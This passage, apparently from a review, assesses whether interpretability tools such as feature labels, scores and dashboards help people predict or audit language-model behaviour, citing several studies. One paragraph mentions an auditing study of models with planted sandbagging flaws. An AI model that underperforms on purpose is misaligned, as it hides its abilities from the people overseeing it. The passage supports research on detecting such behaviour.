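Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour that nobody had trained into a model. Gemma 3, a Google model, misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions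 were no more accurate when it could look up the 15 most active features, with their labels, at chosen points in the text. Two other tools for reading activations didn't help either.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. An analyst who sees a label about input names next to a wrong answer has to guess whether the two are connected. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the prompt or the model's activations, because that would have revealed the answer. Their result therefore applies only to reading labels and is not evidence against the causal tests that a researcher can run with a dashboard.

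There is less evidence about human auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a small team looked for planted flaws in five models but found evidence from the models' internals hard to interpret and trust. Researchers tried features only after the game, when they knew the answers. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned human auditors to work with or without feature dashboards.

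Most studies of how people use these displays have not measured whether users rely on them too much or too little. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer-science students used pages that explained a model's internal activity in machine-written prose, then answered comprehension questions. Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, and the most experienced students answered all of them correctly. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the pages lowered the barrier for beginners, but the study had no comparison group without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. Students can also understand an explanation that is wrong, and an automatic check confirmed only 59 of 68 claims in the explanations for one type of analysis.

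No study seems to have measured how much researchers rely on the scores attached to labels, so it is unknown whether a score of 90 makes them skip the weaker activations or a score of 40 makes them ignore a useful feature. An experiment could test this by showing researchers the same labels with different scores, much as Fregosi and colleagues changed the confidence attached to an adviser's answers. Swapping labels between features would be an easy way to include wrong ones. The researchers would first describe each feature from its texts, then see the label and score and decide whether to change their description. In a second version, they could also test new texts or change the feature, to measure whether a high score made them less likely to do so.
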